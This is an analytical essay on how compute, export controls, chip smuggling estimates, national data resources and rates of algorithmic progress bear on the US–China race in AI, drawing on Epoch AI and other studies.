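Epoch AI tracks three critical components of AI chip supply: advanced wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC dominates the first two. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add AI compute, since new factories take years to build. Even a very rich country can't quickly expand production, although it can outbid others for existing chips.

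The American lead in compute thus depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, machines from the Netherlands, and supplies from China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

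### Electricity and money

Finished chips need a building, power and someone to pay for them. Extrapolating from past growth, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the largest machine in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023.

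China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has about a seventh of the compute, so electricity is not the main constraint. This is evidence against the view of officials such as Wright, who treat energy supply as decisive. Their argument makes more sense as a worry about the future of American data centres, because a country with plenty of chips can run short of power. China is short of chips instead, and its electricity would become a much bigger advantage if it could get more of them.

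American developers have much more money to spend on computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects the world's investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, equivalent to 3% of US GDP. This investment already absorbs most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan named limited access to capital as one cause of the Chinese compute shortage, along with American export controls and the weakness and scarcity of Chinese chips.

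These causes are hard to separate. Even with ten times the money, a Chinese company could not legally have bought Nvidia's best chips, and a company without good chips finds it harder to earn money.

### How export controls work

The US government can block sales of chips made in other countries. Chip designers rely on American software, and TSMC's factories use American equipment, so the United States claims authority over the resulting chips wherever they are. Anyone who wants to send a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Companies that ignore this requirement risk prosecution and the loss of their American suppliers.

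The early controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, including Huawei from 2019. In October 2022 the department restricted all chips above certain technical limits, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the department began requiring licences for the H20 too, in April 2025. It lifted that requirement in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, presumably because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Some of China's shortage is therefore a result of its own government's policy.

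Export controls leave a country with the chips it already has, but those chips quickly become a smaller share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, a country with 10% of the world's compute that received no new chips would have about 3% a year later.

Other governments also affect who can get advanced chips. According to *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026), in June 2026 Taiwan was considering much stricter limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which would bring its rules closer to American ones. Taiwanese enforcement could be especially effective because so many of the chips come from Taiwan.

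### How China works around the shortage

Chinese developers have four ways to get compute under the export controls: using Chinese chips, importing the foreign chips that the controls allow, buying smuggled chips, or renting chips located abroad.

Huawei is the main Chinese source, and in 2025 it overtook Nvidia as the largest supplier of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. It remains very small next to Nvidia worldwide. These are Epoch AI's estimates:

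| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced or sold, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei produces about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and each has about a seventh of the rated speed, so the total computing power of its chips is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is 6%. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the rated speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

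Huawei compares better with Nvidia on price. If the top version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300, and for some inference work that matters more than rated speed. Huawei also joins 384 chips into one tightly connected system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live inference traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training a frontier model is harder on the hardware than inference, because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data and spend more of their time waiting for each other.

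Huawei's chips also depend on foreign parts. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that CXMT can supply in quantity. The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggled HBM in 2028 came to ten times the domestic supply, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

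Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's coarser transistors by stacking layers of processor circuits vertically. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips. Epoch AI's forecast depends on how quickly Chinese factories improve, and it could be too pessimistic. But Epoch AI already assumes that Chinese memory makers will meet their expansion targets, so slightly faster progress than forecast would not close the gap.

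Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

China's legal chip imports depend on American policy, which has changed repeatedly. In 2026 the US government was prepared to license sales to China of the H200, a chip with about the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory. The main condition, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, is that exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that exporters almost certainly can't show this. TSMC and the memory makers have far more orders than they can fill, and some customers offer double the usual price. By IFP's count, factories had already made 250,000 H200s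 for China. If all of them arrived, they would add about a fifth to the compute that China had obtained legally or made itself by the end of 2025.

Smuggling has probably supplied more than that, though the amount is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

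Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up public allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated sales on the Chinese grey market from journalists' reports of how many vendors there were and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the same chips are counted in both estimates. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80%.

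Two cases account for most of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found only about 86,000. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

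Trade statistics are consistent with chip smuggling to China. Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos and colleagues, whose company SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, found similar mismatches in 2026. Such gaps can be innocent, because countries record shipments differently and most servers contain no controlled chips. But the servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

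SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of compute to power in OpenAI's data centres. This estimate extends to a later date than Epoch AI's, so the two are compatible, but it suggests that the true figure for 2025 was not near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

For years, renting chips abroad was the simplest route because it was generally legal. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without moving any hardware into China. Epoch AI's ownership and smuggling estimates both exclude this rented compute, so Chinese developers have had more compute than either figure shows.

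The US government moved to close this route in November 2026 with a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), controlled chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts buyers with American headquarters.

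The effects seem to have been quick. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. It is still unclear how much compute Chinese developers will lose, since the government can grant licences and building in the United States remains an option. Any estimate of how much the controls have slowed Chinese models depends on the measured gap between the two countries.

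### Compute as an outcome

The sufficiency claim could still be true despite all this, because it is about what happens once a country has enough compute, however the country got it. But that makes it much less useful for explaining why some countries are ahead. The United States has most of the world's compute because it has very profitable technology companies, investors willing to fund them, and allies that make the chips and mostly cooperate in denying them to China. Ranking countries by compute therefore largely means ranking them by those things, and a correlation between compute and good models can't show which of them is responsible.

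Success in AI also helps a company get more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large new deals with Amazon and Google. It has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor that had built one of the largest clusters in the world. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and much less than Google as a whole, but demand for its models meant it could pay for more.

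"Inevitably" is the weakest part of the claim, because a country has to keep replacing chips as they wear out or become outdated, and nearly every country needs foreign cooperation to do so. Gulf states with ample money and energy have needed American permission for their largest chip purchases, and a company in Brazil or Thailand that could import advanced chips freely in October 2026 needed a licence by the end of November. The alternative is to build a complete chip industry at home. China has more engineers, electricity and state funding for this than any other country under export controls, but Epoch AI still expects China's leading chip designer to be three to four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

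## What a country's own data contributes

Besides computing power, a country can draw on its own data, and China has often seemed to have plenty. The best-known argument for this is *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China. Lee wrote that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". He thought researchers had already made the main breakthrough, deep learning, and that success in applying it would depend largely on who had the most data.

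Lee mostly used "data" to mean records of what people do. *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne, 2020) quotes a passage from the book about apps that record where their users are at every moment, how they travel to work and what they like to eat. Chinese apps collected more of this data because people used them for so many things. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, also handles payments, maps and games. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports that Lee told a forum China had dozens of times as much data as the United States on mobile payments, meal deliveries and shared bikes. He expected China to match the United States in AI technology within five years.

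Those five years ended in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2025 The Wire China concluded that Lee's prediction had not come true, since most of the new AI business was in the United States. TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China’s AI models* (2025) reports that Lee's own company, 01.AI, gave up pretraining trillion-parameter models in January 2025. Lee had also begun to describe data as a constraint, giving the slower growth of text data as one of two reasons scaling had become less efficient (Sun, 2024).

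The forecast went wrong mainly because language models learn from a different kind of data. A record that someone bought noodles at 12:40 helps a company predict that person's next lunch, but it contains almost none of the knowledge that a model learns from textbooks and code. Chinese models did come much closer to American ones in 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, attributes this to open sharing of models, efficient designs and state support, and doesn't mention consumer records as a cause.

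### Six kinds of data

National borders matter a great deal for some data and hardly at all for the rest:

| Kind of data | Who can get it | What it costs | What it mainly trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Almost any developer | Collecting and filtering; some publishers charge | General models, in pretraining |
| Private user records | The company that runs the service | Little for that company; outsiders often can't buy them | Recommendations, advertising, credit scoring |
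| Government records | State agencies and their contractors | Usually the work of winning and fulfilling a contract | Facial recognition, medical and mapping systems |
| Expert-made tasks | Anyone who can pay the experts | Up to $100 or more for difficult work | General models, in post-training |
| Training environments | Anyone who can build or buy them | Programmers' time, and compute for the model's attempts | Agents that write software or operate computers |
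| Model-generated text | Anyone with a good enough model | Inference compute | General models in post-training; small or specialised models |

Lee was referring to private user records, which belong to companies. WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share theirs with outside developers, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026). China's data security law restricts sharing too. A start-up in Beijing may therefore have no better access to WeChat messages than one in San Francisco. The published summary of Lee's televised dialogue of February 2026 calls private data a company's "moat", and such a barrier works against domestic competitors as well as foreign ones.

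### What police video did for Chinese companies

The best causal evidence that state data helps AI companies comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022). Chinese police forces hire companies to process surveillance video, which the companies can use to train facial recognition software. The paper examines whether this also helped the companies make products for other customers, such as shops.

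Researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's products from an official register of new software and used a neural network to classify the products as commercial, government or general.

The economists couldn't observe how much video each company received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person that government bodies had bought in each prefecture (the level of government below a province). They chose this measure because a dense network records the same faces many times, which makes better training data. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture was above the median when it awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" if it was below.

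A simple comparison of companies before and after a police contract would be misleading, because a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections. The study therefore uses a triple-differences design, which combines three comparisons: before and after a contract, between companies that have and haven't yet received one, and between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. In words, the equation for a company's cumulative number of commercial products is

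products = company effect + period effect + contract effect + extra effect of a data-rich contract

The company effect covers lasting differences between companies, and the period effect covers changes that affect the whole industry. The contract effect covers what any police contract brings, and the last term is the estimated effect of having more data. Both of these effects can change with the time since the company's first contract.

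Three years after a first contract, the estimated increase was 5.8 commercial products for companies with data-scarce contracts and 7.7 for those with data-rich ones. The difference of 1.9 products (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) is 20.2% of the average before the contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, so the companies did not neglect one market to serve the other. But the commercial increase after a data-scarce contract was still about three-quarters as large as the increase after a data-rich one.

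The main worry is that better companies won the data-rich contracts. The winners were older and had more capital, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The result also held when the economists controlled for the companies' earlier size and output, the value of the contract and local income, and when they excluded contracts from Beijing and Shanghai. Data therefore probably had a real effect, although the study counts products and doesn't measure how good most of them were. The neural network also identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time.

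It's much less clear that the finding applies to general models. Police cameras record exactly what a facial recognition developer needs, and private companies have no close substitute. The developer of a general model can use public text, code and made-up problems, so no single government's records are likely to matter as much. The study also compares Chinese companies with one another, so it can't show how far the data moved China ahead of other countries. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could work for health and satellite data. This is plausible because governments hold so much of both, but those uses are specialised too.

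Even in facial recognition, companies got the state's video by winning contracts, so a state can hold a huge amount of data that most of its AI developers never see.

### Large holdings of poor data

Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) gives the official total size of these datasets as 1,565 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) at the end of June, up more than 60% in three months. Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Max model on 36 trillion tokens, which would take up around 0.15 petabytes as plain text. The official collection is about ten thousand times larger, so most of it is presumably images, video and instrument readings, and its size is a poor guide to how much it would help a language model.

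Chinese experts see shortcomings in the country's data despite its large volume. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck. Lin (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and blamed commercial practices, regulation and poor use of public data. Li, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, found China's text collections lacking in both quantity and quality.

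Zhang Xianghong, a government adviser quoted in Huanqiu's *张向宏:大力发展数据工厂 为人工智能提供充足“燃料”*, said that the models on the market have similar abilities because private and specialised industry data don't reach model developers.

Zhang, who wants China to build "data factories", and Li and colleagues, who propose a national platform for text, have a reason to stress the shortage. But *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, also found that although China leads in raw data volume, much of the data is fragmented, of poor quality or inaccessible. The government's data agency seems to agree. Qiu (2026), in *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设*, reports from one of its meetings that model companies used to ask whether data existed and now ask whether it is relevant, good enough and plentiful enough.

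Chinese policy has made the public supply of data worse. Courts posted 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, according to HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), and censors keep deleting web pages. Some of what remains is official media. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* examined CulturaX, an open training collection, and found that state-coordinated media made up 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

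Careful selection of training data can make up for a large shortfall in quantity. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives the example of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The developers removed duplicates on a large scale, selected documents for quality, changed the mixture of data between training stages, and tested and refined candidate mixtures. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B has 32 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 3 trillion for xAI's Grok 4, and learned from far fewer tokens than the leading models.

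Stanford HAI calls Olmo's results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. That description is generous, because Olmo scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. Olmo's score is still very good for such a small model, but it is not due to data selection alone, because the developers also trained this version to reason before answering. Olmo's developer publishes its training data and methods, so developers in any country can use them.

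### How much public text is left

Public text gives no country much of an advantage, because most developers can collect the same web pages, and they may not be able to collect much more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. It expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate.

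Some leading researchers think developers have already used up the good training text. The web is still growing, but by one estimate that Stanford HAI cites, AI wrote more than half of the new articles published online in early 2025.

The shortage is worse for Chinese-language text, though one popular statistic exaggerates it. The Next Web reports that 1.3% of web content is in Chinese and nearly half is in English, based on figures from the tracking company W3Techs. Those figures count websites, and one Chinese website can hold a vast amount of text. In Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers use, Chinese made up 5.2% of the data and English 43.2% when Sinolytics reported on it in 2024. English therefore has about eight times as much text as Chinese in Common Crawl, compared with almost forty times as many websites in the W3Techs figures.

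Chinese developers can also train on English text. Yet China's data agency says Chinese-language data makes up 60 to 80% of the training data for most domestic models. If that is true of the best models, their developers rely heavily on Chinese-language data, which is scarcer than English data.

As free text runs short, developers increasingly pay for text. Amazon licensed the *New York Times* archive in May 2025. Anthropic bought millions of printed books to scan, destroying them in the process. In China, Huaxia Publishing House has forbidden anyone to train AI on a new translation, in a warning printed in the book.

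### Data that money and compute can produce

Developers can also commission new data, such as a difficult legal problem written by an expert, with a full solution and a marking scheme. Huanqiu's *魏亮:高质量数据集是大模型性能提升关键* quotes Wei Liang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology as saying that labelling by top experts can cost tens of dollars or even more than $100, apparently per item. At $100 each, a million items would cost $100 million, which a leading American developer can easily afford. Surge AI, which sells this kind of work, has passed $1 billion in revenue.

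China has plenty of data labellers, with about 140,000 in seven pilot cities, but its data agency says the work is moving from simple labels towards tasks that need experts. As that happens, the number of doctors and engineers willing to do the work will increasingly matter more than the total number of labellers.

A training environment is a simulated workplace where developers train a model by reinforcement learning. It might contain a copy of an online shop or a faulty program, along with a way to check whether the model completed the task. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

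Model-generated text, usually called synthetic data, can be even more directly a product of compute. A developer gives a model a set of problems, collects many answers to each, and keeps only those that pass a check. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 4 trillion tokens and a quarter of them pass. The developer gets 1 trillion tokens of usable data for

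2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹²) = 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is nearly as much compute as DeepMind used to train the whole of Chinchilla.

Models can deteriorate when developers replace real text with synthetic text, although keeping real text in the mixture can prevent this. According to Stanford HAI, mixing the two can make pretraining five to ten times faster in some cases, but the final model is no better than one trained on real data. Pretraining on synthetic data alone has worked only for small models and narrow tasks. The evidence for synthetic data is much stronger in post-training, where it improves reasoning and the handling of long documents. This may be partly because a program can check a mathematical answer far more easily than an essay.

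Compute and data are therefore linked. A country with more chips can generate and test more training data, and a country whose AI companies earn more can buy more work from experts. China's shortage of chips also somewhat limits its supply of data, except where its developers can train models on the outputs of stronger foreign ones (distillation).

Epoch AI's essay on software progress argues that better data produced much, perhaps most, of the recent gain in training efficiency. If that's right, data still matters a great deal to how good a model is, but a country needs to be able to make or select good data, and a large population or archive doesn't guarantee that.

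### What remains national

**Languages.** *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) quotes analysts who consider language data a "more winnable" contest for China than chips. The Chinese computer scientist Sun Maosong wants the authorities to digitise archives, ancient manuscripts and regional dialects, which few foreigners could do. This would improve AI's knowledge of China, but it probably wouldn't do much for its ability in mathematics or programming, which models can learn in any language. Alibaba's models already support 119 languages, so a country also doesn't need its own developers to get a model that speaks its language.

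**Industrial records** are the strongest case for a Chinese data advantage. Luong argues that cheap open models allow Chinese factories to adopt AI widely, that the factories then produce data nobody else has, and that this data improves the next models. These models can be small and don't need the best chips, so export controls would do little to stop the process. In Luong's example, a Guangdong factory used cameras and AI to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. That gain is useful but very small, and the resulting model would be trained on data from only one production line.

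The argument is stronger for robots, because the web contains little data on how to grip and move things. But owning factories doesn't automatically give a country that data. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation of a draft Chinese plan, comes with a note that data for systems that act in the physical world is a particular bottleneck. Jiang's *The world faces an AI data crunch* (2026) reports that the plan is meant to produce tested datasets for manufacturing, robotics and other fields by 2028.

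The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's list of wanted datasets, *高质量数据集需求清单*, includes video, touch and joint-position data for skilled robot hands, recorded at 30 or more readings a second, with all sensors synchronised to within 16 milliseconds. Collecting this data requires setting up robots and recording them. China makes a lot of robots and may well collect it first, which would matter if transformative AI depends on physical work. But some Chinese robot makers, including AgiBot and Fourier, have published their datasets for anyone to use.

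Military records, such as sonar recordings and drone footage, are probably the hardest data for foreigners to get. They could improve a country's target recognition or submarine detection, but there is little reason to expect them to make a general model more capable. Secrecy also keeps them from most of the country's own developers.

**User feedback** shows developers where their models fail, such as when a programmer rejects a suggested change. China's developers have an advantage at home because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products there. American companies learn from users across much of the rest of the world. Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, and developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's models by the end of 2025. But Alibaba can't see what people do with a copy that runs on their own computers. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged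 that the United States probably still had the advantage in high-quality training data, and that companies in both countries were probably training on what their users write.

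## How better methods reduce the compute required

The same chips and data produce more capable AI each year because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less training. Researchers call this fall in the training compute needed for a given capability "software progress". Many call it "algorithmic progress", although better data also contribute to it. Software progress complicates the claim that a country with enough compute will reach transformative AI, since an amount that is too small today could be enough in five years.

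OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for $73. An essay from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better training data. This breakdown is a guess, but if it is about right, the improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 100 over seven years, or slightly less than a factor of 2 a year.

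### Effective compute

Effective compute, which combines better methods with more chips, has a simple formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain compares current methods with those of a chosen base year. Suppose methods improve threefold each year, and a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Two years later, a run of the same size would achieve what would have taken 3² × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer who kept up with that trend would use 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Matching the result with 2024 methods would take 2.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 225 times the compute of the original run.

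Published growth rates for effective compute vary with what they include. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, more spending and better algorithms to estimate growth of about ten times a year, which it calls conservative. This calculation assumes that methods and chips are interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Some advances, such as handling images or using software tools, give models new abilities that are hard to express as saved compute.

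### Fitting a statistical model

One way to estimate the rate of software progress is to fit a formula to a large collection of AI models. A simple version is

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

where k is the number of points a model gains from ten times the compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. If k is 10 points, and models trained with the same compute score 5 points more after a year, software progress is 10^(5/10), or about 3.2 times a year.

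Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI used a more elaborate model in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar halving time of 9 months for image recognition, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months. Even so, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and data, and 5 to 40% to new algorithms.

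This result is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers only pretraining and ends before the first reasoning models. It was also less certain than it looked. With updated data, the 95% interval became 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho and colleagues had also assumed that every developer's methods were equally good on a given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, pointed out that this assumption could greatly bias the result if, for example, the developers with the most compute also had the best methods. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho conceded that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

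Ho and others fitted the simpler formula in 2025 and estimated that better methods cut the compute required about 6-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. A different fitting method gave 20-fold. All these estimates depend on the value of k, which came from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama.

### Following the cheapest model

The alternative is to pick a level of capability and record the least compute that anyone has used to reach it. If the record is 10²⁵ FLOP in January and 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, the compute required has fallen tenfold in a year. This method needs fewer assumptions, but few models set a record at any given level, so one unusual model can change the estimate.

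The best-known recent estimate of this kind is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Aaron Scher did the analysis for MIRI's technical governance team. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks for models released between 2023 and 2025, then drew a trend line for each score level to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was almost 60-fold.

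Two of Alibaba's models show how such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall about 40-fold a year. However, Scher notes that the newer model is more expensive to run because it reasons at length before it answers.

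The trend lines are erratic. The rate was about 2 times a year at one score level and about 30,000 times a year at another. The steeper line begins with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, too large a drop to plausibly reflect one week's progress in AI methods. After a critic objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model. The average rate fell to 44 times a year, but the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

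Scher's figure is a catch-up rate, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier could be slower, because followers know that the level is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a country that is behind, but it shouldn't be used to predict how far the leader could get without more chips.

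Running a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared what users paid to achieve a given benchmark score between April 2024 and late 2025, and found that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep profit margins low, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. That left a fall by a factor of about 3 a year. On one science benchmark, prices fell much faster for the highest-scoring group, by a factor of 31 a year, than for the lowest, by a factor of 1.7. The essay that discusses nanochat attributes most of the improvement to distillation, since small models get better as the large models whose outputs they are trained on improve.

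Ho's essay considers the training estimates together and gives a best guess that better methods, in post-training as well as pretraining, cut the compute required by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho admits that he might give a different number on another day. The interval is wide enough to support almost any view of what a country with few chips can achieve. Over three years, the compute required would fall by a factor of 8 at the low end and 125,000 at the high end.

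### Better data or better algorithms

A rate of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and Ho doubts that their design differences explain such a gap. Better data may explain much of it. Another possible explanation in Ho's essay is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

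Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the data explanation directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose a published model design and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of design and data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute required by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of only about 15, equivalent to a factor of 1.57 a year.

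That is well below the other estimates, and Patel and Han give good reasons for the gap. Their largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute of a frontier model, they tested fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they left out post-training and synthetic data. Careful filtering may also help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. They think better designs helped mainly by making it possible to train on huge clusters, which a comparison of small models can't show. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gains came from data, but he sees signs that algorithms may now be contributing more, such as reinforcement learning that works and new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

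### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the other explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

One study took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, including the rule for adjusting the parameters and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute required by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the study could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

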